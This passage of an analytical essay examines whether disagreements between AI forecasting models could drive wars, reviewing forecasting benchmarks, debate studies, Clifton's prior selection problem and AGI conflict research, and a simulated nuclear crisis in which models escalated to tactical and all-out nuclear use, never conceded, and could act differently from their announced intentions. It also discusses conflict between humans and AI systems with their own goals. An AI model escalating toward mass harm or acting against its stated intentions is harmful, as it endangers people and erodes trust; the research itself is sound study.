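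Spiro also notes that human forecasters' errors typically correlate at only 0.1 to 0.3. If researchers calculated that figure in the same way, it has the same flaw, so the models may well be more alike than people are. But the human figure comes from separate work that used different questions.

### What models assume about a country or a plan

Some models make different forecasts before they are given any evidence about the case. Nemkova (2026), in *The Limits of LLM Forecasting*, gave Meta's Llama 3.3 and OpenAI's GPT-4o the name of a country and a 30-day period, and asked whether deaths from armed conflict would rise more than 30 percent above their recent level. In seven countries whose wars get little English-language coverage, such as Myanmar and South Sudan, Llama predicted escalation in all 210 cases, but it happened in 53. In Belarus, Iran, Israel and Poland, which get a lot of coverage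 relative to the amount of violence, GPT-4o predicted no escalation in all 120 cases and missed the five escalations that occurred, including the one in Israel in October 2023.

The 210 cases and the 120 cases are different sets, so the models did not contradict each other every time. Nemkova's accuracy figures imply that GPT-4o predicted escalation in about 145 of the 210 cases, and Llama in about 35 of the 120. The two models gave opposite answers on roughly three in ten cases in each set.

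These answers look a lot like priors. A simple statistical model that used eleven facts about recent violence, but not which country they came from, did better overall than either language model. When Nemkova added three months of event counts to the question, both language models did worse overall. The paper doesn't report whether the counts brought their answers closer together.

Fey and Ramsay would presumably reply that the two models learned from different texts, so their disagreement comes from different information. Meta could in theory give OpenAI its training data, but GPT-4o could not take in trillions of words in a prompt. OpenAI would have to train a new model on them, which would amount to replacing its forecaster with one more like Meta's.

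Some models also give more optimistic estimates than others. In *OptimismBench* (2026), 16 models separately estimated the chances that an undertaking would succeed and that it would fail, which should add up to 100 percent. Fourteen models leaned towards success, and only Anthropic's most advanced models leaned towards failure. The lean depended partly on the later training that developers use to shape a model's behaviour. This training reduced the lean in every Qwen model tested and increased it in every Llama model.

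A bias of this kind could produce mutual optimism even if both governments used the same model. Suppose the model overrates every plan's chance of success by 5 points, and A and B are evenly matched. If each government asks about its own campaign, each gets an answer of 55 percent. Their expectations then differ by 10 points, the largest gap that still allows a peaceful settlement if war costs each of them $5. Each government could protect itself by also asking about the enemy's campaign and checking that the two answers total 100 percent.

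Careful reasoning may not make models agree either. In *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (2026), 19 models assigned numbers to 11 expressions such as "unlikely" and "possible." When they had to explain their answers, each model became more consistent with itself, but the models disagreed more with each other. This tested only vocabulary, but it suggests that some differences between models are systematic and would remain after more reasoning.

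### Five models and one war

The best available evidence on the gap comes from *When AI Navigates the Fog of War* (Li, Li and Zhou, 2026), which tested five models on the war that began in February 2026, when the United States and Israel attacked Iran. The war started after the models' training had ended, so they could not have memorised what happened. The researchers chose 11 moments between 27 February and 6 March and wrote 42 questions about what would happen next. For each question, every model received the same news articles published before the moment it concerned, up to 480,000 characters.

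The researchers scored each forecast by its distance from the outcome. Since the outcome is the same for all five models, the difference between two models' scores on a question equals the difference between their probabilities. For some questions the paper also makes the outcome clear, so readers can work out each model's forecast from its score.

| Question | Kimi K2.5 | Qwen 3.5 | GPT-5.4 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Gemini 3.1 Flash |
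|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Will the US strike Iran directly? | 85% | 80% | 75% | 90% | 75% |
| Will the US put sanctions or diplomacy first? | 41% | 60% | 60% | 36% | 65% |
| Will Iran retaliate? | 88% | 90% | 80% | 95% | 85% |
| Will Britain become directly involved? | 20% | 15% | 55% | 18% | 65% |
| Will Iran leave its nuclear non-proliferation commitments? | 85% | 85% | 80% | 66% | 95% |
| Will anyone use nuclear weapons? | 5% | 15% | 8% | 3% | 15% |

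Models that make the same error can still disagree about how likely an event is. On the question about Iran's commitments, all five models predicted that Iran would probably leave, but it had not done so by the time the researchers scored the answers. Although Claude and Gemini both made this error, their estimates were 29 points apart.

Five models make ten pairs, so the 42 questions give 420 comparisons. The two forecasts in a comparison differ by about 14 points on average. They differ by more than 10 points in about 38 percent of comparisons and by more than 40 points in about 8 percent. On 10 of the 42 questions, the highest and lowest forecasts are at least 50 points apart.

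If A and B each picked one of these models without knowing which way it leaned, each side's model would rate that side's chances higher than the rival's model did about half the time. They would then have no possible deal in about 19 percent of cases if war cost each side $5, and in about 4 percent if it cost each side $20. This calculation assumes that models disagree about who would win a war as much as they disagree about these questions, none of which was about who would win. They might disagree more, because the result of a whole war is harder to predict than whether Iran will retaliate, or less when one side is plainly stronger.

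The disagreement about Britain seems to be between two theories of how governments decide. Claude gave weight to the absence of Royal Navy warships in the Gulf and to Britain's staying out of the first strikes. Gemini gave more weight to opposition politicians, such as Nigel Farage, who were demanding that Britain join in. The news given to both models included all of these facts.

But some of the gaps probably have more mundane causes. The published results contain one forecast per model for each question, so they don't show how much a model's forecast would vary if the question were repeated. The models also seem to have used different parts of the news. On whether Iran would retaliate, Claude's full answer mentioned Iranian missile strikes on American bases as already reported, while GPT-5.4's was written as if the United States had not yet attacked. Either the models overlooked different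 articles in a very long file, or the files differed slightly.

#### Did the forecasts converge?

The models' predictions grew more alike as the war went on. None ever predicted a traditional world war, and all dropped their early predictions of a quick resolution. At the last point studied, they mostly predicted an untidy, unofficial ceasefire, with heavy fighting pausing after some weeks.

The average gap between two models' probabilities rose from about 12 points on the 13 questions from 27 and 28 February to 14 points on the 25 questions from the next few days and 21 points on the four questions from 6 March. This does not show that the models were moving apart, because the questions differed each time and the last set was very small. Li and colleagues did repeat five general questions at every moment, including one about a global war, but they describe the answers in words rather than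 giving probabilities. Asking for a probability on the same question each time would have better tested whether shared news brings models together.

#### How much comes from the search

Rival governments' models would usually each search for their own evidence rather than work from the same file. Tao, Li and Fan (2026), in *ForecastGym*, found that the choice of search service can matter more than the choice of model. They took 150 open questions from prediction markets in September 2026, and every two days they saved the results from four search services. After the questions had closed, they gave the saved results to four models. Switching the search service changed a model's Brier score by up to 0.043, more than the difference between the best and worst models.

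This result is about accuracy, so it doesn't give the size of the gap. But it suggests that two governments whose models disagree should compare their search results before they attribute the disagreement to the models. Differences in search results are private information in Fearon's sense, and the governments could remove them by exchanging files.

Tao and colleagues hid any item that revealed a question's market price, because a model could copy it. In *LLM-as-a-Prophet*, Yang, Mahns and colleagues (2025) also gave every model the same material, but included the latest prices. Similar forecasts in that setting might mean only that the models had all looked at the same market price, which would not be available in a secret crisis.

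### What models gain from talking

Discussion can make a group of models more accurate or reduce the disagreement among its members without doing both. Suppose three models put A's chance of winning at 20, 50 and 80 percent, and after a discussion they all say 50. The 60-point gap has closed, but the group's median forecast is still 50 percent, so its score has not changed.

Schneider and Schramm (2025), in *The Wisdom of Deliberating AI Crowds*, scored medians of this kind. Groups of three models forecast 202 questions, read each other's forecasts and reasoning, then forecast again. Some groups had one model each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and others had three copies of the same model. Each group's members either all received the same background information or each received a different part of it. The score was log loss, the negative logarithm of the probability a forecast gave to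 the actual outcome, so lower is better.

| Group | Background information | Log loss before | Log loss after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three developers | shared | 0.501 | 0.481 | −0.020 |
| Three developers | split | 0.475 | 0.453 | −0.022 |
| Three copies | shared | 0.525 | 0.545 | +0.020 |
| Three copies | split | 0.517 | 0.525 | +0.008 |

Only the first change was statistically significant, and Schneider and Schramm did not adjust for having run four tests. That change was also small, raising the probability given to the true outcome on a typical question from about 60.6 to 61.8 percent. The split groups did not gain more, even though their members had different information to share. The background information may have been of little use, since it did not noticeably improve the first forecasts either.

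*Diverse Evidence, Better Forecasts* (Li, Tao and colleagues, 2026) tested three copies of GPT-5.4 mini on 375 prediction-market questions, with up to 30 documents for each. All three copies read the same half of the documents, and the researchers divided the other half among them. The copies then exchanged forecasts and reasons before forecasting again. This method had a Brier score 12 to 18 percent better than the strongest alternatives, and most of the benefit from discussion disappeared when every copy had read the same documents.

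This experiment resembles Aumann's coin example, with documents instead of tosses. Because the three copies start with roughly the same prior, it can't show what happens when models with different priors read the same documents.

#### Models that had to agree

Barrera-Lemarchand, Sigman and Navajas (2026) provide the most direct evidence on whether discussion resolves disagreement between models, in *The Wisdom of Artificial Deliberative Crowds*. They put small models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google into a chat room and told them to discuss a question for up to ten rounds and try to reach a consensus. In one study, the models rated 100 machine-learning papers from 1 to 10. All 600 discussions ended in agreement.

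Afterwards, the researchers asked each model for a private rating and told it that it could keep the agreed number, return to its first one or choose another. For 82 of the 100 papers, the private ratings matched the agreed number exactly. The models' ratings also came to predict the human reviewers' verdicts better. Groups of copies of one model gained nothing from talking, as in Schneider and Schramm's trial.

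If the models had firmly held different priors, a few short messages should not have removed the disagreement. Perhaps their first ratings were only loose impressions. They may also have agreed because the researchers told them to. The private ratings are only weak evidence against mere politeness, because each model had just reread a conversation in which it accepted the agreed number. A scale of whole numbers from 1 to 10 also makes exact agreement easier than a probability would.

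Barrera-Lemarchand and colleagues did test probabilities in another study, in which the models forecast 44 results at the 2026 football World Cup. The groups had to agree on a winner and on the probability of that result, and their forecasts were more accurate than an average of the models' separate forecasts. The researchers did not ask the models for private forecasts afterwards, so the study does not show whether the agreement lasted.

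In a study where models estimated the number of plastic disks in a jar, those that held a discussion improved more than those that saw only each other's numbers. Unlike Aaronson's perfect Bayesians, who need only the numbers, these models apparently also needed each other's reasons.

Nothing in these experiments rewarded a model for refusing to agree. A model advising one side in a territorial dispute would have a reason to refuse, or its government might tell it to.

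### Forecasts that depend on the side

In the experiments with lawsuits, people's forecasts shifted towards whichever side they represented. A model could have the same bias, so two governments could get conflicting forecasts from two copies of the same model.

Prasad and Nguyen (2025), in *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win*, had ten models debate policy questions over three rounds. After each of its speeches, a model gave a private estimate of its chance of winning. Only one side can win, so the two estimates should add up to 100 percent. The last two columns of the table show how far their sum exceeded 100 percent on average, which corresponds to the gap g between two rivals.

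| Debate | Average estimate, first round | Average estimate, last round | Excess, first round | Excess, last round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Different models | 72.9% | 83.3% | 46 points | 67 points |
| Two copies of one model | 64.1% | 75.2% | 28 points | 50 points |
| Two copies, told that each has a 50% chance | 50.0% | 57.1% | 0 points | 14 points |

By the last round, two copies of the same model were on average so optimistic about winning that no deal would have been acceptable to both, even if war had cost each side $20. They also grew more confident after reading their opponent's arguments, although at least one of them should have become less confident.

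Private information can't explain this. A debater may know what is in its own last speech before its opponent has read it, but each debate has one winner and one loser, so well-founded estimates of the chance of winning have to average 50 percent across all debaters. Different priors can't explain the debates between copies of the same model, because the copies had the same prior. That leaves some kind of bias, which was stronger in some models than in others. When told that they had exactly a 50 percent chance of winning, OpenAI's o3-mini gave a first estimate of 50 percent every time, while Gemini 2.0 Flash gave a first estimate of 36 percent on average.

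The models date from early 2025 and are much weaker than current ones. A more basic problem is that they were judging their own speeches. A model that overrates its own writing will expect to win a debate from either side, but working for a government need not make it overrate that government's army. In the motorcycle experiment, the players predicted a judge's decision from testimony that neither of them had written, which is much more like forecasting a war.

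Some evidence suggests that a role changes how a model treats such material. In *Modeling Motivated Reasoning in Law* (2025), models that summarised court cases for people in different legal roles included different facts and reasoning depending on the role. Babcock and Loewenstein's plaintiffs and defendants were similarly selective in weighing the arguments in their file. A neutral model could therefore give a government a slanted forecast if it relied on another model's summary of the intelligence. Leaving the role out of the instructions might not help, because a model that has worked for a government for some time can probably infer whose side it is on.

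A direct test would give models from different developers the same account of a military dispute between A and B and ask each for the chance that A wins. The experimenter would tell the model that it advises A in some runs, B in others, and nobody in the rest. If the models that advise nobody also repeated their forecasts and exchanged all their reasons, any remaining difference between two developers' models would plausibly reflect different priors. Cost is unlikely to prevent such a test, since Prasad and Nguyen ran all their debates for $13.

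## Whether differently trained AI systems would fight over their forecasts

Suppose such a test showed a lasting gap between two developers' models. A's model puts A's chance of winning at 70 percent and B's model puts it at 50 percent, although both have read the same file and explained their reasoning. The developers' options depend on which part of the training produced the gap.

In principle, the developers could find out how much of their 20-point disagreement comes from private information by pooling their training data and each retraining its own model on the whole collection. If the new forecasts are 64 and 56 percent, 12 of the 20 points came from data that only one developer had, which is private information however large and unwieldy it is. The other 8 come from how each developer turns data into a model: the architecture, the objective that training rewards, and the random numbers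 that set the network's initial state. Neither developer has any evidence left to share, so these 8 points act as a difference in priors. If war costs each side $5 of a $100 prize, a gap of more than 10 points rules out a deal, so the original disagreement rules one out but the remaining 8 points do not.

Some of these causes are easier to defend than others. If a developer trains the same model again from different random numbers and the forecast moves from 64 to 58 percent, the developer has no good reason to insist on 64. Hanson's origin argument is strongest here, because the random numbers carry no information about who would win a war. A developer may have a better case for its architecture, since it can point to questions on which the architecture has done well, but the rival can examine that evidence too. Training objectives are a mixed case, because the scores that human raters gave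 to a model's answers are data the developer could share, but a habit of cheerfulness that the raters happened to reward is not evidence about any war.

Much of what a model learns in training comes from evidence it cannot pass on, so in a negotiation this knowledge works like a prior. For example, a model trained on ten thousand reports about supply columns may have learned that a certain kind of offensive stalls, but be unable to name any of the reports or state the pattern. An experienced officer with a feel for morale has the same difficulty.

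Unlike the officer, the model can be copied, so A could give B the whole network and B could query it without limit. B would then know everything the model predicts, but might still not know whether its low forecasts for offensives came from the reports or from an accident of training. B needs to know that before deciding how far to change its own forecast. Testing both models on past offensives missing from their training data would help, though perhaps only with forecasts about offensives. For someone trying to prevent a war, it seems best to count knowledge held in a network as a prior for as long as nobody can extract it. Better tools for interpreting networks would let rivals share some of that knowledge as information.

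### The prior selection problem

Clifton (2020), in *Equilibrium and prior selection problems in multipolar deployment*, argues that AI agents built by different developers will not have the same priors by default. An agent with limited computing power, whose beliefs are some complicated property of a neural network, could reasonably have many different priors. Agents are especially likely to have different priors about what other agents are hiding, because observation does little to correct those beliefs. Bayesian Nash equilibrium, the usual way to analyse games with private information, assumes that the players share a prior over the hidden facts. Clifton calls the problem of getting agents to share a prior the *prior selection problem*.

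The example in the post is extortion. An agent called Threatener tells another, called Target, that it will do something terrible unless Target hands over some resources. Threatener may really have bound itself to carry out the threat, or it may be bluffing, and Target can't tell which. Suppose that yielding would cost Target 20 and that the threat, if carried out, would cost it 100. Refusing a bluffer costs nothing. If q is Target's *credence* (its subjective probability) that the threat is binding, refusal has an expected cost of 100q. Target therefore yields only if 100q is more than 20. In general, it yields if

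q > (loss from yielding) / (loss from execution),

which here means a credence above 0.2.

Carrying out the threat is bad for Threatener too, so it binds itself only if it expects Target to yield. It can't observe q and has to rely on an estimate, r. The threat is made and carried out when

q < 0.2 < r.

| Threatener's estimate of Target's credence (r) | Target's actual credence (q) | Result | Target's loss |
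|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | Threatener threatens, Target yields | 20 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | no threat | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.5 | no threat, though it would have worked | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | Threatener threatens, Target refuses, Threatener carries it out | 100 |

If the two agents have a common prior and both know it, r equals q and the last row cannot happen.

Threatener also has a secret, so this is not a pure case of divergent priors. It knows whether it is bound, and if it could prove that it was, Target's credence would rise to 1 and Target would pay. The two agents could also avoid disaster without a common prior. If Threatener learned that Target's credence was 0.1, it would make no threat, even if it still thought 0.5 was the sensible figure. The harm comes from Threatener's mistake about what Target believes, whereas two governments with divergent priors about a war can know each other's forecasts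 exactly and still have no deal.

#### Shah's objection

In the comments on *Equilibrium and prior selection problems in multipolar deployment*, the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah questioned whether priors were the right way to describe the problem. Shah preferred to say that an agent does badly when it doesn't know who its partner is. Shah argued that if just one of the two agents understood the other, results should be fairly good, and that if nothing were random, no threat would be carried out. Shah added that developers who could coordinate well enough to give their agents the same prior might as well deploy a single agent. Shah also worried that the language of priors and equilibria favours solutions that work only for ideal reasoners.

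Clifton replied that developers can coordinate on exactly the features that would let their agents know who their partner is. Working through the formalism also shows that Bayesian reasoning does not remove the problem. Clifton hoped the formalism would lead to practical methods but admitted that it had not yet done so. Another commenter suggested a case between Shah's two extremes, in which developers might agree on a prior but not on what their agents should do in every possible situation.

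Shah seems right about the extortion example, where one accurate belief about the partner is enough. The objection applies much less to a war over forecasts, because each side may already understand the other perfectly.

### Agreeing on a credence in advance

The most demanding of Clifton's remedies is for the developers to build one agent together, which would leave no second forecast to disagree with and no deal between two agents to enforce. But rival governments would have to trust the shared agent before they had settled their dispute, and Critch's theorem implies that owners with different beliefs would want it to place bets between them.

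Developers could instead keep separate agents and coordinate on their learning algorithms, so that the agents always form the same credences from public information. The agents might share a mistake about who would win, but there would still be a range of deals that both expected to be better than war. A larger obstacle is that each developer would have to reveal its best forecasting methods to a competitor, and keep using the agreed methods even after finding better ones.

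The least demanding proposal applies only to high-stakes encounters. The developers agree beforehand on a loss function, which is a rule for scoring how well a credence fits data that both sides have seen. When a crisis comes, both agents adopt the credence with the best score. Suppose the rule is squared error, and the shared record contains 20 threats that a target refused, 6 of which the threatener carried out. For a credence p the total error is

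6(1 − p)² + 14p²,

which is smallest when p is 0.3. Both agents use 0.3, Threatener knows that Target will yield, and Target loses 20 instead of 100.

If the record had included 20 more refused threats, from a group of agents that never followed through, the shared credence would have been 0.15 and Threatener would have made no threat. The choice of record is therefore worth 20 to Target, and the two sides will argue about which past cases are comparable, just as general staffs argue about past wars. They are more likely to agree before either knows which of them will make the threats.

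With very little data, the rule still needs a prior. If A won the only comparable war on record, minimizing squared error means giving A a 100 percent chance of winning the next one. The developers could add a penalty for extreme credences, but that amounts to adding imaginary wars to the record. Even so, negotiating over a few imaginary wars in peacetime looks easier than reconciling two theories of war in a crisis.

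Simply averaging the credences that the agents report would give each agent a reason to exaggerate. Suppose A believes it has a 70 percent chance of winning, B believes A has a 50 percent chance, and they divide the $100 according to the average. Honest reports give A $60. But A gains 50 cents for each percentage point it adds to its report, and B gains the same for each point it subtracts. If both exaggerate as far as they can, A reports 100 percent and B reports 0, so the average is 50 percent in every dispute, whatever the evidence. Clifton points out that in the extortion example, Target would understate its credence that the threat was binding.

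Another weakness of all the methods for combining credences is that an agent can agree to use a credence without believing it. Suppose A thinks it has a 70 percent chance of winning a $100 prize, war costs each side $5, and the agreed rule gives A a 50 percent chance. A is supposed to accept $50, but it still privately expects $65 from fighting. Either something must bind A to the agreement, or its developer must have built it so that the agreed figure is its only forecast.

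#### Models of the game as well as the odds

Two agents may disagree about which moves are available or what each side wants, as well as about probabilities. Clifton (2021), in *Collaborative game specification*, proposed that such agents should first agree on a common model of their situation and then use it to bargain. Clifton noted that their private models could differ even if they had learned from the same dataset.

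The illustration is a version of Chicken, a game in which each player wants to hold firm while the other gives way, and the worst result is that both hold firm. Each agent sees the true payoffs with a small random error. By default, each follows whichever solution has the higher total payoff in its own version of the game. Because their errors are independent, both hold firm a quarter of the time. Under the proposed method, they report their versions, average them and play the solution of the averaged game.

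An agent could bias its report in its own favour. To discourage this, each agent refuses to combine reports that differ by more than a set amount, and both then fall back on their default behaviour. Clifton accepts that this rule will also prevent some honest pairs from reaching agreement.

This works well when the two models are noisy estimates of the same truth, since averaging them removes some of the noise. It is less promising for divergent priors. An honest rival whose forecast is 40 points away looks the same as a liar, so the pairs that most need the method can't use it. As Clifton acknowledges, the method also moves the prior selection problem to the developers, who have to expect the same range of situations when they choose their agents' reporting rules. Two agents can also agree on a bad model. If both underestimate the chance of a false alarm, they may put nuclear weapons on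 a sensitive trigger.

### Where divergent priors fit among the causes of war

*When does technical work to reduce AGI conflict make a difference?* (Clifton, Martin and DiGiovanni, 2022) is a sequence of essays on when research could reduce conflict between artificial general intelligences (AGIs), AI systems with roughly the full range of human abilities. In one of the essays, *When would AGIs engage in conflict?*, Clifton lists the ways agents that maximise expected utility could end up in a conflict that leaves them all worse off. The main ones are private information that an agent can't or won't disclose, inability to commit to a settlement, and miscoordination, as when two agents bind themselves to incompatible demands. Clifton means the list to be complete, apart from a few unlikely cases.

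Clifton's list does not include divergent priors about who would win. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) gives seven risk factors for groups of AI agents, including information asymmetries and commitment problems, and it also leaves out divergent priors. The omission may be partly a matter of classification. If two rivals with divergent priors fight instead of betting because the loser might not pay, Clifton's list would count that as a commitment failure.

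The omission matters more for the remedies. Clifton suggests that AGIs could make copies of themselves that inspect each other and report back only what is needed for a bargain. An agent with a secret weapon could disclose its strength if its rival first promised not to exploit what it learned. The two could then hold a lottery that gives each side the same chance of winning it would have had in a war. If the agents can disclose and commit in this way, an efficient agreement always exists.

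That solution relies on both sides computing the same chance of victory from the disclosed strengths. If A's model gives A a 70 percent chance of winning and B's model gives A 30 percent, the agents do not know what odds to use for the lottery. Inspection would show each agent exactly why the other disagrees, but not which of them is right. They would have to bet on something both can check instead, and the loser would still have to honor the bet.

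### A simulated nuclear crisis

The most detailed recent evidence on how AI models behave as rivals comes from *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, February 2026), which reports on 21 games between GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, totalling 329 turns. Each pair of models met six times, and each model also played once against a copy of itself. In each game, the two players led invented nuclear powers, one with better technology and more warheads, the other with a much larger army.

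On each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its rival's next move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. Both sides chose at the same time from 30 options, ranging from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. The models saw descriptions of the options but not the scores Payne gave them, which ran from −95 to 1,000. Whichever side had escalated further gained territory. Actions above a certain score also had a small chance of accidentally escalating beyond what the side intended, and only that side knew it was an accident.

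In 95 percent of the games at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, and in 76 percent at least one escalated as far as threatening the other's cities. A side's action reached all-out nuclear war three times. Gemini chose it once, and GPT-5.2 reached it twice by accident, after choosing a campaign of tactical strikes in one game and a final nuclear warning in the other. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession, even when it was losing badly.

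| Model | Average error in predicting rival's move | Average bias | Predictions at least 200 points too low | Games in which it used nuclear weapons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85 points | 6 too high | 6% | 86% |
| GPT-5.2 | 97 points | 43 too low | 11% | 64% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 149 points | 55 too high | 8% | 79% |

The models misread each other, sometimes disastrously. But the most accurate forecaster used nuclear weapons in the largest share of games, and the model that most underestimated its rivals used them in the smallest. One would not expect this if misperception caused the escalation, though three models are too few to prove much.

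#### Did the models expect different winners?

Payne recorded 90 pieces of data on every turn, but not a model's estimate of its probability of winning, so nobody can calculate the gap between the two sides' forecasts. Predictions of the rival's next move can't be used instead, because two leaders could disagree about whether there will be an air strike tomorrow and still agree about who will win, or the reverse.

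In a game with a 12-turn limit, Claude had nearly won by turn 11 and wrote in its reasoning that its opponent's resolve might be cracking. GPT-5.2 then threatened Claude's cities and won. Claude was plainly too optimistic, but GPT-5.2 may not have been. In another game with a deadline, GPT-5.2 used nuclear weapons on the last turn after reasoning that "the alternative is certain strategic defeat". Its rival would probably have agreed that GPT-5.2 would lose if it held back. Against other models, GPT-5.2 lost all four games without a deadline and won six of the eight with one, which suggests that the deadline mattered more than any difference in forecasts.

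The games between copies of the same model support the same conclusion. Two copies of Claude reached the nuclear part of the ladder by turn 4 and finished in seven turns. Two copies of Gemini reached it on the first turn. Two copies of GPT-5.2 played all 40 turns without going beyond nuclear signalling. Differences in training can't explain why Claude and Gemini escalated against their own copies. Differences in information still could, because the two leaders received different briefings and accidents were secret. Each model also played only one such game.

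The rules probably account for much of the violence, because escalation gained territory, the briefings warned that weakness would be fatal, and the models could not offer to divide what they were fighting over. Newer models have since replaced all three of these models.

Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, asked eight models to recommend one of a fixed set of options for a real country in each of 151 scenarios, and collected about 380,000 answers. In the 76 scenarios about escalation, the share of answers that chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use ranged from 8 percent for ERNIE to 23 percent for GLM. Nearly all of these were threats. Gemini chose nuclear use most often, in 1.9 percent of its answers. Single recommendations are very different from a long contest, but these figures make it harder to read Payne's results as evidence of a general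 tendency toward nuclear war.

In pairwise comparisons of the eight models, 27 of the 28 pairs gave significantly different patterns of answers about escalation. This does not show that their forecasts of who would win differed, because two advisers who both see a 60 percent chance of victory can make opposite recommendations if one cares more about casualties. Some of the variation was also noise. A model gave the same answer in all five identical runs on only 43 percent of the escalation prompts. The models also had at least one assumption in common, since seven of the eight chose nuclear options most often when the country they were advising was North Korea.

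Neither study traces any escalation to differing estimates of who would win. Payne could have measured these estimates by asking each model on every turn to estimate its chance of winning.

### Reasons to expect less conflict than among people

Models from different developers learn from much of the same public text and share many mistakes, whereas two general staffs may have studied different wars in different languages. The overlap between models should reduce some disagreements, though their forecasts of the Iran war still differed by 14 points on average.

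Developers can also investigate where a disagreement came from by retraining a model with one ingredient changed. Human rivals can rarely isolate a cause this way, since an officer can't be raised again in the other country. If B adopted A's training objective and its forecast moved most of the way to A's, the two sides would have found a cause of their disagreement. They could then stop arguing about the military balance and ask which objective has produced better forecasts, though they might still disagree about how well that record carries over to war.

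The most important advantage of AI systems may be a greater ability to keep promises. Clifton describes a "value handshake", in which two AGIs build a successor whose goal is to carry out their treaty. If the successor were strong enough to collect from the loser, A and B could bet on their disagreement instead of fighting over it. Divergent priors would then be dangerous only to agents that cannot commit to such agreements. But Clifton warns that a stronger ability to commit could also make threats more tempting and lead more agents to commit to incompatible demands, and that partial improvements might make conflict worse before complete ones made it better.

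### Reasons to expect more

Most of these advantages require openness between rivals. Companies already guard their training data and methods, and a government would guard those of a military model much more closely. Clifton adds that competitive pressure may be greatest early on, when designing a more transparent successor takes time that a competitor could use to get ahead. AI systems might also be able to start a destructive conflict before they can inspect a rival's mind or build a trustworthy successor.

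Specialised training could undo much of the overlap between rival models. Suppose each government takes a commercial model and trains it further on secret reports and millions of simulated battles. If A's simulator rewards a reckless advance and B's rewards patience, each model will be trained on a huge number of battles that support its own side's doctrine. The simulated battles provide no evidence about the world beyond what the simulator's designers put into them, but a model trained on them may be as confident in its forecasts as if the battles had been real.

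Cheap fighting shrinks the disagreement that peace can survive. If drones and computer attacks reduce the cost of a conflict to $1 for each side, the forecasts can be no more than two points apart. Machines may also come to mind the cost less. Clifton suggests that training which rewards agents for beating their opponents, instead of for doing well, could produce spite. Suppose war costs each side $20, and each counts a dollar lost by its rival as worth 50 cents to itself. The rival's losses then cancel $10 of the $20. Conceding a dollar also hurts more, by $1.50 instead of $1, because the rival gains what the agent gives up. Measured in shares of the prize, the cost of war to each side falls to

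(20 − 10) / 1.5 ≈ $6.70,

and the two forecasts can differ by only about 13 points instead of 40.

AI systems may fight faster than people can follow, but they can also negotiate faster, and a procedure with a hundred rounds of announcements might take them seconds. That would help with disagreements caused by private information, but it would do little for divergent priors, which only new evidence can bring together. Faster negotiation does not make evidence about armies, allies and public patience arrive any sooner.

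Evidence is even scarcer for new kinds of war. In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, Goldstein applies the bargaining model to a conflict between people and AI systems with goals of their own, and argues that the two sides would be unusually likely to disagree about who would win. They would have no earlier wars of this kind to learn from, AI benchmark scores can't be converted into chances of victory, and nobody knows how well existing weapons would work against such an enemy. Goldstein considers the objection that both sides might find victory equally hard to estimate and still make the same estimate. He replies that people and AI systems may have very different "epistemologies", or ways of getting from data to predictions, and that people are likely to be overconfident. Two AI systems would presumably think more alike than a person and an AI system would, but they would have just as little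 experience of the new kind of war, so their forecasts would still depend mostly on their priors.

AI could also give rivals a new disagreement, about how much their relative power will change. Goldstein expects AI capabilities to grow quickly and sometimes suddenly, and a state that expects its rival to overtake it has a reason to attack first. Clifton notes that the rising side could prevent this by compensating the declining side for its future weakness, but the two would have to agree on how much weaker it will become. Suppose A and B agree that each would have a 50 percent chance of winning a war today. A's model predicts that B's chance will rise to 80 percent within a year, while B's model predicts 55 percent. B offers compensation for a shift of 5 percentage points, but A wants it for a shift of 30, so their different forecasts could lead to war even though they agree on today's odds.
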